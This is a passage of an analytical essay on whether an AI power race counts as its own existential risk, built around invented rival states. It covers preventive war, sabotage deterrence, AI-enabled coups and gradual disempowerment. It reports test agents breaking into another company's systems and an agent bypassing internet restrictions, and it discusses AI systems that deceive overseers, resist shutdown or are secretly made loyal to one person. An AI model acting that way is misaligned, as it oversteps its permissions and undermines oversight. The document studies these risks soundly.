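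Later that year, companies paused some of their work despite the competition. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

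OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

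These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which competition forces every company to ignore danger. Most of the pauses followed incidents that the companies could not easily dismiss, which fits the models in which companies slow down once the danger looks high enough. The companies may also have been protecting themselves from lawsuits and regulators. A break-in at another company harms the developer responsible for it in a way that a small contribution to everyone's risk of extinction does not.

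The August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A company can pause briefly without falling behind if its rivals need months to catch up or are pausing too. The race models concern the decision to launch a system that could determine who dominates, and no company has yet had to make that decision with a rival a few weeks behind. So the pauses are better evidence of how companies respond to visible accidents than of what they would do at the end of a power race.

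The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the latest joint commitment, does not change the incentive to hurry. Six AI and chip companies signed it on 29 September 2026, agreeing to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits could still make the systems safer, but in Gan's model, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

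### A risk factor by construction

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because speed is useful only for beating rivals. The race therefore creates the entire risk in the example with a 60% chance of disaster. By Ord's measure, that makes the race an enormous risk factor, but the 60% already counts as risk from loss of control.

This follows from the model's assumptions rather than from evidence about the world. A real developer without rivals might still cause a disaster through greed, impatience or a mistake, in which case the race would account for less of the danger. The model also could not reveal unassigned risk if there were any, because the only disaster it includes is a failure of the winner's AI.

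The other possible outcome, a working AI, counts as a success no matter what the winner does with it, even if Norland's leaders use theirs to rule Velia forever. At e = 1, the losing team regards the winner's success as no better than a disaster, perhaps because it expects permanent subjection. In the model, this fear explains why the loser would take risks, but subjection itself does not add to the probability of disaster.

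The later models define disaster somewhat more broadly. Stafford and colleagues include an unintended nuclear war and the theft of a weapon of mass destruction by terrorists, so a disaster need not involve a loss of control. Racing still causes harm by leading someone to deploy a dangerous technology too early. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a state might attack a rival to stop it from gaining power, but leave this out to focus on the dangers of the technology itself. If neither state in Stafford and colleagues' model ever deploys anything, the competition continues forever and both get a modest negative payoff. The model cannot represent a competition that gradually takes control away from humans while every system works as intended.

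## Can a race end in war or in one side's permanent rule?

A race can end in catastrophe even if every AI system does what its operators ask. Velia might start a nuclear war to stop Norland from winning, or Norland might win and make its rule permanent. Both endings seem to fit under the ordinary headings of war and tyranny. The race would add a separate risk only if it could produce a form of war or tyranny that those headings don't cover.

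### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why they sometimes fail. They may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets and reasons to bluff. One of them may be unable to promise credibly that it will respect the settlement later. Or the prize may be impossible to divide. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this account to AI. Both writers find the third reason less convincing, because most conflicts involve several issues and the two sides could even draw lots.

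When two sides expect the balance of power to shift, the main difficulty is that the side gaining power may not keep its promises. Suppose Norland and Velia are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 40 to each, so both would prefer an equal split. But suppose they also expect Norland to have superintelligence next year and to win any later war 95% of the time. War will then be worth 85 to Norland, so it will have no reason to leave Velia more than 15. Velia therefore does better by fighting now, which is worth 40, than by waiting, which would get it at most 15.

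Norland wants to avoid a war, so it promises to leave Velia 40 even after the shift. But next year it could get 85 by force, and no court could enforce the promise. Velia's leaders might trust Norland's present government and still doubt the next one. Norland could offer concessions in the meantime, but a year of them may not make up for what Velia expects to lose afterwards.

Public statements can make such a promise even harder to believe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese or Russian official could reasonably worry about what the democracies would do with that superiority.

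AI might also make promises easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, and Delaney suggests that a superintelligence could be unwilling to help its country disempower others. Velia would still need to check that Norland had built its system this way and that nobody could retrain it later.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual argument for racing also give rivals a reason to attack early. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate a nuclear power, it must be able to stop that power from retaliating. A rival that understands this has to act before the system exists. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would stay limited. They think the option of a non-nuclear attack might make war more likely, because the attacker would expect a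 milder response. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

They argue that Norland could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Velia might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then Norland would have no rival to race against. Norland might hide its progress, but this would be hard because the project would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or Velia might think it had a good chance of winning the race, but that requires the race to be very close. Velia would have less reason to attack if it could steal Norland's models, but then Norland would lose its lead.

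### Less time in a crisis

Secrecy about AI could also lead two governments to disagree about who would win a war. Suppose Velia has secretly broken into Norland's military networks. In a confrontation, neither side backs down, because Norland does not know its forces are compromised and Velia expects the break-in to give it an advantage. Velia could settle the disagreement by revealing the break-in, but Norland would then repair its networks. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could lead two states into war in this way, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

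Automated command could leave leaders too little time to discover such a mistake. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. One side's automated system reacts to an apparent threat, the other side's system reacts to that, and the fighting escalates before anyone understands what is happening. A hotline between the two governments would be too slow to help. Brundage adds that the Cold War powers had a long time to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, whereas a new AI system could change the balance within weeks or months.

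Several governments have promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may strengthen the pressure on states to attack early, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

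### How likely is a preventive war?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of one over AGI is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If Norland had the monopoly, it might be more likely to bomb Velia's data centres than Velia would have been to bomb Norland's beforehand. One plausible reason is that Norland would already have seen what its system could do, while Velia would have had to risk war based on a forecast.

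Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if its rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. An AI race could also inflame the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

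If the war in the invented example were nuclear, it might cost each side 40 instead of 10. Attacking now would then be worth only 10 to Velia, while giving in might leave it with as much as 15. The more destructive a preventive war would be, the less attractive it becomes, unless Velia's leaders think they can keep it limited or expect to be left with nothing if they give in.

The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025) discusses a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, and summarises its answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because a minister who takes superintelligence seriously may do more to prevent a loss of control but may also be more willing to bomb a data centre.

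### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Velia has much less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons will still protect it after Norland has superintelligence. Fearon thinks they probably would. He argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that even a state without AGI is dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of the attacker's cities. To disarm Velia, Norland would have to find and destroy almost all of its weapons in a single attack that it could never fully rehearse.

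Fearon considers several ways AI might change this. If it made perfect missile defence possible, Velia could smuggle small nuclear weapons into Norland and hide them near its cities. If it became very good at predicting military plans, Velia's generals could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he suspects that nuclear weapons would not be among the world's five biggest problems then. He concludes that a sudden military advantage is too unlikely to justify intensive racing or a pre-emptive attack.

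Rendall and colleagues reply that superintelligence is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They also point out that even groundless fears of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon accepts that if AI weakened existing nuclear forces, trying to restore them could be dangerous.

His argument is strongest against a race for world dominance. If he is right, Norland could not force Velia to disarm, so Norland would have little prospect of ruling the world permanently and Velia would have little reason to attack in desperation. But if Velia's leaders wrongly expected to lose their deterrent, they could still start a war to prevent a dominance that Norland could not achieve.

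Governments might also fight over much less than permanent world rule. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect "near-total disempowerment" if only the United States had superintelligence. The paper counts either the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's great-power status as disempowerment on that scale. Neither would necessarily be an existential catastrophe, so a government could risk a war that destroyed humanity's future to prevent a defeat that humanity would recover from.

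### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the fear of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. (Hendrycks also co-wrote the taxonomy that gives AI races a class of their own.)

If Norland tries to build a superintelligence, it may lose control of the system or keep control and use it against Velia. Velia is in danger in both cases, so it has reason to disable the project before Norland finishes. Norland should expect this and not try. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions that Velia could take:

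- **Espionage:** it spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
- **Covert sabotage:** it tampers with training data or models so that the finished system disappoints.
- **Open cyberattack:** it disables cooling systems or power stations.
- **Physical attack:** it bombs data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- **Wider hostilities:** it threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

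They think Norland could not easily protect itself. Hypersonic missiles can destroy data centres above ground, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. Total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

MAIM can begin without a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and that countries might restrain their own projects to avoid provoking an attack. To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from attempts at dominance.

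*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by the political scientists Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examines the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three restates the main objections: the threat is not credible, it has no clear threshold, and the resulting standoff would be unstable. The Norland example shows why these problems are serious. Velia would have to be willing to bomb a nuclear power over a computer project. It would also have to decide which training run justified an attack, although a dangerous run may look much like the last harmless one. And if Norland thought it was a few weeks from finishing, it might hurry instead of stopping.

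Rendall and colleagues cite two other critiques, both from April 2025. In one, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes that MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. The other is "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because the punishment is much milder. A government that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one that starts a superintelligence project may lose a data centre, which it can rebuild. Norland might accept that risk for a chance to rule the world. Covert sabotage could also backfire if Velia's tampering made Norland's system harder to control and Norland deployed it without noticing.

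A clearer rule might help with the threshold problem. Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a coalition's threat to enforce safety standards that everyone knows in advance. Norland could avoid enforcement by meeting the standards, but it cannot be sure of avoiding a pre-emptive strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. If Velia could survive whatever Norland's AI did, it would have less reason to strike first.

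If MAIM worked, it would delay superintelligence, which would reduce the risks of both uncontrolled AI and permanent rule but add some risk of war. Whether the reduction would outweigh the added risk depends on how often states would have to carry out their threats, and nobody has evidence about that.

### Ruling without followers

Even brutal dictators have needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers had to fire on crowds, officials had to collect taxes, and engineers had to keep the power grid running. When enough of them refused, the regime could fall. A ruler whose AI systems did this work would have much less to fear if people refused.

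Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controls a system able to defeat other states would also have a decisive advantage over everyone at home. The controller might be a single company, project leader or part of the security services. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI project might use an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal" to one person. This loyalty might be hard to detect, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones.

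Suppose the head of Norland's AI programme secretly trains its systems to put her orders first. Those systems help build the next generation and pass on this loyalty. The army, hurrying to stay ahead of Velia, gives the systems control of its drones, communications and logistics. When she cancels an election, some officers object, but they no longer control the weapons. Nearly everyone else has lost control, but this is not a loss of control in the usual sense, because the systems remain aligned with her.

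To rule Velia too, she would need a large lead in technology. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps advancing and nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dominance that might follow. One lets a state subdue its rivals in many ways but leaves their nuclear deterrents intact. The other, a "strategic monopoly", overturns the nuclear balance as well. Norland would need a strategic monopoly, the kind of dominance Fearon doubts, to rule Velia against its will.

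The winning side would still have to make its rule permanent. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the heirs quarrelled, the people revolted or a foreign army invaded. AI systems that followed the same instructions for centuries might prevent a succession struggle. Surveillance and robot police might prevent a revolt, and a ruler who controlled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because nobody has seen such a regime. A regime that lasted two hundred years would be terrible, but humanity might still recover from it.

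A race could also produce permanent tyranny even if neither side wins. If Norland and Velia both hurried to automate their armies, each could fall to a coup, and nuclear weapons could then protect the two dictators from each other.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had to win the race to prevent tyranny. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance, and he feared that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule last. He also argued that a democracy with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

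In the race models, a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. But the lead that makes Norland safer from accidents also gives Velia more reason to attack. As Katzke and Futerman note, a race close enough to keep Velia from attacking would leave Norland no spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead long enough to use for safety and a rival that accepts that lead peacefully. Rendall and colleagues think he assumed that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

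Even if the plan worked against China, it could fail to preserve constitutional government in the United States. Katzke and Futerman note that Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on the wisdom of the American founders, who divided power between branches of government. But an AI system strong enough to defeat China might also be too strong for Congress and the courts to restrain. People can refuse illegal orders, and an AI system would provide the same check only if it put the constitution above its operators' instructions. A government in a race would have little time to design such a system and would probably do the work in secret.

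This reply is convincing against the claim that a democratic victory would be enough to prevent tyranny, but weaker against the claim that it would be better than an authoritarian one. Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-dominated world would be preferable to a Chinese or Russian one if the United States stayed democratic. Elections, courts and a free press might not stop a coup, but they would give someone a chance to notice it. Aschenbrenner's case is fairly strong if somebody is certain to build superintelligence soon, but much weaker if the two states can verify an agreement that neither will build it, as Katzke and Futerman recommend.

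### Where these endings belong on a list

The table shows the most natural heading for each version of the two endings, and whether someone compiling a list of risks in 1960, with no thought of advanced AI, could have included it.

| Ending | Heading | On a list from 1960? |
|---|---|---|
| A strike on data centres leads to nuclear war | War | Yes, under nuclear war |
| Automated systems start a war by mistake | War | Yes, as accidental nuclear war |
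| The two sides fight with engineered diseases | War or engineered pandemics | Probably, under biological war |
| One dictator rules the world for ever | Tyranny | Yes, but with a low probability |
| Each state becomes a permanent dictatorship | Tyranny | Yes, but with a low probability |
| A popular government fixes its values for ever | Lock-in, if the list has that heading | Probably not |

The motive for preventive war would have been familiar in 1960. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An analyst in 1960 could not have foreseen a dispute over data centres, but she would have counted the resulting war correctly. She would also have known about permanent tyranny from George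 Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), though she would probably have thought it unlikely because real dictators needed followers and eventually died.

The race therefore changes how likely these endings are more than it changes which headings a list of risks needs. The main exception is the last row. Suppose Norland's government is popular and well-meaning, wins the race without a war, and gives every AI system in the world a permanent duty to uphold its values. Few people would call this tyranny, yet humanity could lose most of its potential if those values were badly mistaken. A list with entries only for war, tyranny and uncontrolled AI would omit this case. But a single company with no rivals could lock in its values just as well, so an entry for lock-in would fill the gap better than an entry for the race, which would leave out the company.

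The endings are also linked, so preventing one may not lower the total risk by that ending's full share. Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentration of power as three barriers that a state must pass in turn to win. In an invented example, the race carries a 5% chance of a war from which humanity never recovers. If there is no such war, there is a 10% chance of losing control, and if humans keep control, there is a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk is 31.6%, with 5 percentage points from war, 9.5 from loss of control and 17.1 from tyranny. Solving alignment would remove the 9.5 points but raise tyranny to 19, because more races would reach the last barrier, so the total would fall by only 7.6 points.

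## Can competition itself be the catastrophe?

Endless competition is the best candidate for unassigned risk among the four endings imagined for Norland and Velia. Neither state attacks or wins, and every AI system does what its owner asks. But each state keeps handing decisions to AI to keep up with the other, until people can no longer control either country.

### Why each side delegates

Suppose the two states compete for influence worth 10. They share it equally if they make decisions at the same speed. If one lets AI decide while the other waits for its officials, the faster state gets 9 and the slower one gets 1. Each state also values keeping humans in charge at 3.

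| | Velia keeps human control | Velia delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland keeps human control** | 8 each | Norland 4, Velia 9 |
| **Norland delegates** | Norland 9, Velia 4 | 5 each |

Norland and Velia each do better by delegating, whatever the other does, because 9 is more than 8 and 5 is more than 4. Once both have delegated, neither has more influence than before, and both have lost something they valued. The payoffs have the same order as those for racing in the first section, but here the harm doesn't depend on an accident or a war.

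The states then face the same choice about the next kind of decision. They might start with military supplies and go on to budgets, weapons and diplomacy. After some years, their officials no longer know enough to check the systems' work. A state that wanted to take back control would have to retrain its officials while its rival carried on at full speed.

In this example, a state would refuse to delegate if it valued human control at more than 4. A government might well value the last few decisions left to humans, such as whether to switch the systems off, far more than control of military supplies. But the harm from refusing may also have grown, because a fully automated rival could take much more from a state that stopped delegating. The argument for an irreversible loss of control depends on this harm continuing to exceed the value of keeping control.

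### Which AI systems survive

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a similar handover driven by economic or national competition. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but stop after it has needed no correction for months or years. A company that once gave its system detailed instructions for each advertisement starts asking only for a new campaign, and eventually gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

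Competition also affects which systems spread. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants do. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets these conditions, because companies use many different systems and copy the most successful designs. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to do worse.

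Even a small advantage could eventually put less scrupulous systems in the majority without anyone intending it. Suppose they make up 1% of all systems, and their numbers grow 5% faster than those of the others in each generation. They would be in the majority after about 95 generations, or about eight years if companies replaced their systems every month.

Hendrycks expects the most influential AI systems to become selfish, meaning that they act to survive and spread with little regard for humans. But a system that deceives its overseers and resists being switched off is misaligned, whatever made it that way, so this part of his argument makes competition a cause of misalignment, a familiar hazard. It also assumes that buyers cannot reliably detect and reject systems that cheat. Only his argument about delegation applies when every system does what its owner asks.

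Bostrom described an older version of the worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which beings that spend time on love, art and play lose out to beings that only work. Digital minds might replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nobody conscious was left. An economy like this could be highly productive yet contain nothing of value. Bostrom thought preventing it might require a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could control the competition.

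The table shows how such a loss could happen. Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* calls it "value erosion". The 3 points could stand for leisure, privacy or mercy instead of human control. If a value makes a state less competitive, both states may give it up, even if everyone in both countries would prefer to keep it.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Andrew Critch gives a more detailed example, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies start using software that recommends better management decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all their work. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than humans can follow, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

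At first, people are delighted. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators cannot show that the companies are harming consumers. Even the companies' boards become unsure whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended, and too important to people's basic needs, to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

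Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks and governments that try harder to keep up, but it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the result does not depend much on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon rejoins them, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away.

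Critch offers two compatible explanations of the disaster. One is that many people and systems each contributed to it, which suggests giving all of them stronger preferences against harming humanity. The other is that pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from control, which suggests reducing that pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more. Making one company's system safer would not be enough, because its competitors would carry on as before.

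However, the production web is not a clear case of obedient AI. The companies' real objectives come from their training and are opaque, and the companies end up killing their owners. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so systems that did what shareholders wanted would have warned them.

A defender of the example could compare it to overfishing. Each boat serves its captain well, but the fleet destroys the fish that every captain depends on. This is a fair answer if the owners know the danger and still cannot agree to stop. It is less convincing if nobody asks the software about the danger, because a sensible owner would ask.

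### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known recent argument comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who call the process "gradual disempowerment". The conference version of their 2025 paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. That reason disappears if AI can do everything people now do for these systems.

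Suppose Norland gets 95% of its taxes from automated companies and relies on robots for its army. A strike or a refusal to serve would no longer worry the government much. It could still hold elections and pay generous pensions, but it would have less to lose by ignoring the voters. If a minister proposed slowing automation to give people more influence, her colleagues could reply that Velia would overtake them.

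The argument depends on changes to culture and government as well as jobs. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), AI-generated content would transform culture, and governments would come to rely on an effective bureaucracy with no real democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their economic power, but automated companies could use their growing wealth to influence the state.

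Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from a takeover by misaligned AI because no system has to seize power or deceive anyone. Norland's tax system could follow the tax ministry's instructions perfectly, but the ministry has its own interests, which citizens could influence when it needed their money. Technical work to make the system more obedient to the ministry would not restore that influence.

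The British monarchy shows how formal authority can outlast real power. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over taxes. However, one English king was executed and another deposed in the struggle over this power, which suggests that people at the top notice when they are losing control and fight to keep it.

### Would obedient AI prevent it?

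Many critics think this self-interest would stop the process if AI systems were reliably aligned with particular people. Norland's president could ask her AI adviser whether a reform would turn her into a figurehead, and reject it if the answer was yes. She would only need to want to keep her job, even if she didn't care about humanity or cooperate with Velia. A few people might end up with most of the power, but humans would still be in control.

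That outcome would usually belong under tyranny. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself, because humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if one billionaire ruled the Earth and the AIs still obeyed him, even if he had killed almost everyone else. Few people would accept that definition of fulfilled potential. But the comment shows that if alignment were solved, nearly everyone might lose control, rather than everyone.

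But good advice would not remove the president's dilemma. Her adviser might tell her that delegating will eventually make her powerless and that refusing will let Velia dominate Norland next year. Two well-informed leaders could still end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Their advisers could help them negotiate a way out, provided each side could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

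How hard it is to refuse to give up human control depends on how much that control slows growth. Suppose Norland and Velia start with equal economies. Norland reinvests everything its automated economy produces, while Velia spends some of its output on people and so grows at 95% of Norland's rate. When Norland's economy is 10,000 times its original size, Velia's will be about 6,300 times its original size, or 63% of Norland's. But if human control halved Velia's growth rate, its economy would be only 100 times its original size, or 1% of Norland's.

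Feeding and housing people might cost a rich automated economy very little. Having them approve every important decision could slow it down a great deal, because machines would spend most of their time waiting. So the disagreement is partly about whether people can stay in control by setting goals and checking results, as shareholders are supposed to do with a company. If they can, Velia may be able to keep human control indefinitely and still compete, but probably not if a useful check takes months and the competition moves in hours.

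Tom Davidson doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might handle complex problems much better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

Delegating a decision need not mean losing control. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate still controls her life, because the surgeon works for her and she can leave the hospital. Norland's citizens would lack that control if the AI systems served a ministry that no longer needed its citizens, or if they could not reverse the handover after it went wrong. A handover to AI that promoted everyone's interests might not be a catastrophe, but competition gives Norland a reason to delegate before it knows which kind of handover it is making.

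### Would people let it happen?

Davidson also argues that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as its problems appeared. If unemployment rose or officials lost control of their departments over twenty years, voters would have several elections to respond. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might become obvious only when it was too late to resist, which makes early work on those risks more urgent.

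More broadly, Jedlička says the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only positive feedback, in which each change makes the danger worse, and leave out the negative feedback that might slow or reverse it. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", but real people form movements, elect new governments, refuse to use products and sometimes revolt. Jedlička thinks such resistance makes a smooth decline unlikely and sudden turns more likely.

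Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some resistance, but argue that those who resist the pressure to replace humans will eventually lose out to those who do not. This is a serious reply in the case of Norland and Velia. A successful campaign against automation in Norland would protect human influence there, but might give Velia the advantage. The campaigners would have to win in both countries, or persuade the two governments to sign a treaty.

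But the reply does not show that resistance would fail. Norland's voters might accept a smaller share of world influence in return for running their own country, especially if nuclear weapons protected them from invasion. In the table, they would value human control at more than 4. Governments also control companies much more easily than they control each other, so they could regulate a production web at home even without a treaty.

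Jedlička adds that people respond to expectations as well as events. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, Norland might automate its army because it wrongly believes Velia is about to do so, and Velia might then follow. He uses the term "social singularity" for such a sudden social upheaval, caused by the expectation that very advanced AI will arrive. It could stop the handover, but it could also lead to violence long before humans lost control.

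Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as a guide to what might happen, not as proof. They make it hard to believe that disempowerment is inevitable, but they do not rule that out, because nobody has seen people try to reclaim power from institutions that could work, fight and govern without them.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies dangers by how they lead to catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

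Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock can start a chain of failures through the economy, politics and the military.

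A race can lead to either kind of catastrophe. Norland's laboratory accident would be decisive if the system took over in a few days. The same race could lead companies to release many flawed products that slowly weakened society. Kasirzadeh's distinction describes how a disaster unfolds, not what drives it, so it cannot settle whether the race is a separate risk.

Endless competition is gradual, but it does not quite match Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which institutions weaken until they collapse. In Norland and Velia, the ministries and factories stop serving people, but they may work better than ever, and there may be no triggering event. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both ideas under "gradual loss of control". It defines the category by accumulating disruptions and a critical event, but its example is AI replacing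 workers until people cannot afford to survive.

### Is the race the hazard here?

The case for calling the race a hazard in endless competition is that ending the rivalry would remove the harm, and that there is no other obvious hazard for the race to act on. Every AI system is obedient, and none would be dangerous if the two states stopped pushing each other to delegate. The first point is not enough alone, because ending the race might also have prevented Norland's laboratory accident, where an out-of-control AI system did the damage.

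Yet a treaty between the two states might not be enough. Companies inside Norland would still compete, and Critch's production web requires no rivalry between states. A world government might also hand its decisions to AI because AI was cheaper or its officials were lazy. For this reason, the invented figures in the first section include some risk of a gradual loss of human influence even without the race.

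It is also doubtful whether endless competition is a power race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a race needs a finishing line, and in this ending nobody reaches one. Norland and Velia may still hurry because they believe a decisive lead is just ahead. But if they gave up hope of dominating each other and kept automating only to protect their exports, they would no longer be in a power race, yet people could lose control in the same way.

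So competition can plausibly be the main cause of an existential catastrophe without misaligned AI, war or a tyrant, but it need not be competition for dominance. An entry for gradual disempowerment would cover the states, the companies and the lazy world government, while an entry for the AI power race would cover only some of these cases. Several lists already have something like a gradual disempowerment entry, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's and Bostrom's from 2002, which has a category called "whimpers". Those lists already cover this risk, but a list with entries only for misaligned AI, war and tyranny would miss it.

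An entry named after the outcome can still obscure the cause. For gradual loss of control, Chin recommends managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's social and economic needs. Norland could do both and still have the same reason to delegate its next decision before Velia does.

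## Is an AI power race different in kind from earlier arms races?

Lists of existential risks usually include nuclear war but not the nuclear arms race, so anyone who wants a separate entry for the AI power race has to explain why it should be treated differently. The AI race is partly unprecedented, which could be a reason, but the danger that most clearly sets it apart is loss of control, which these lists usually include already.

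### What earlier arms races did

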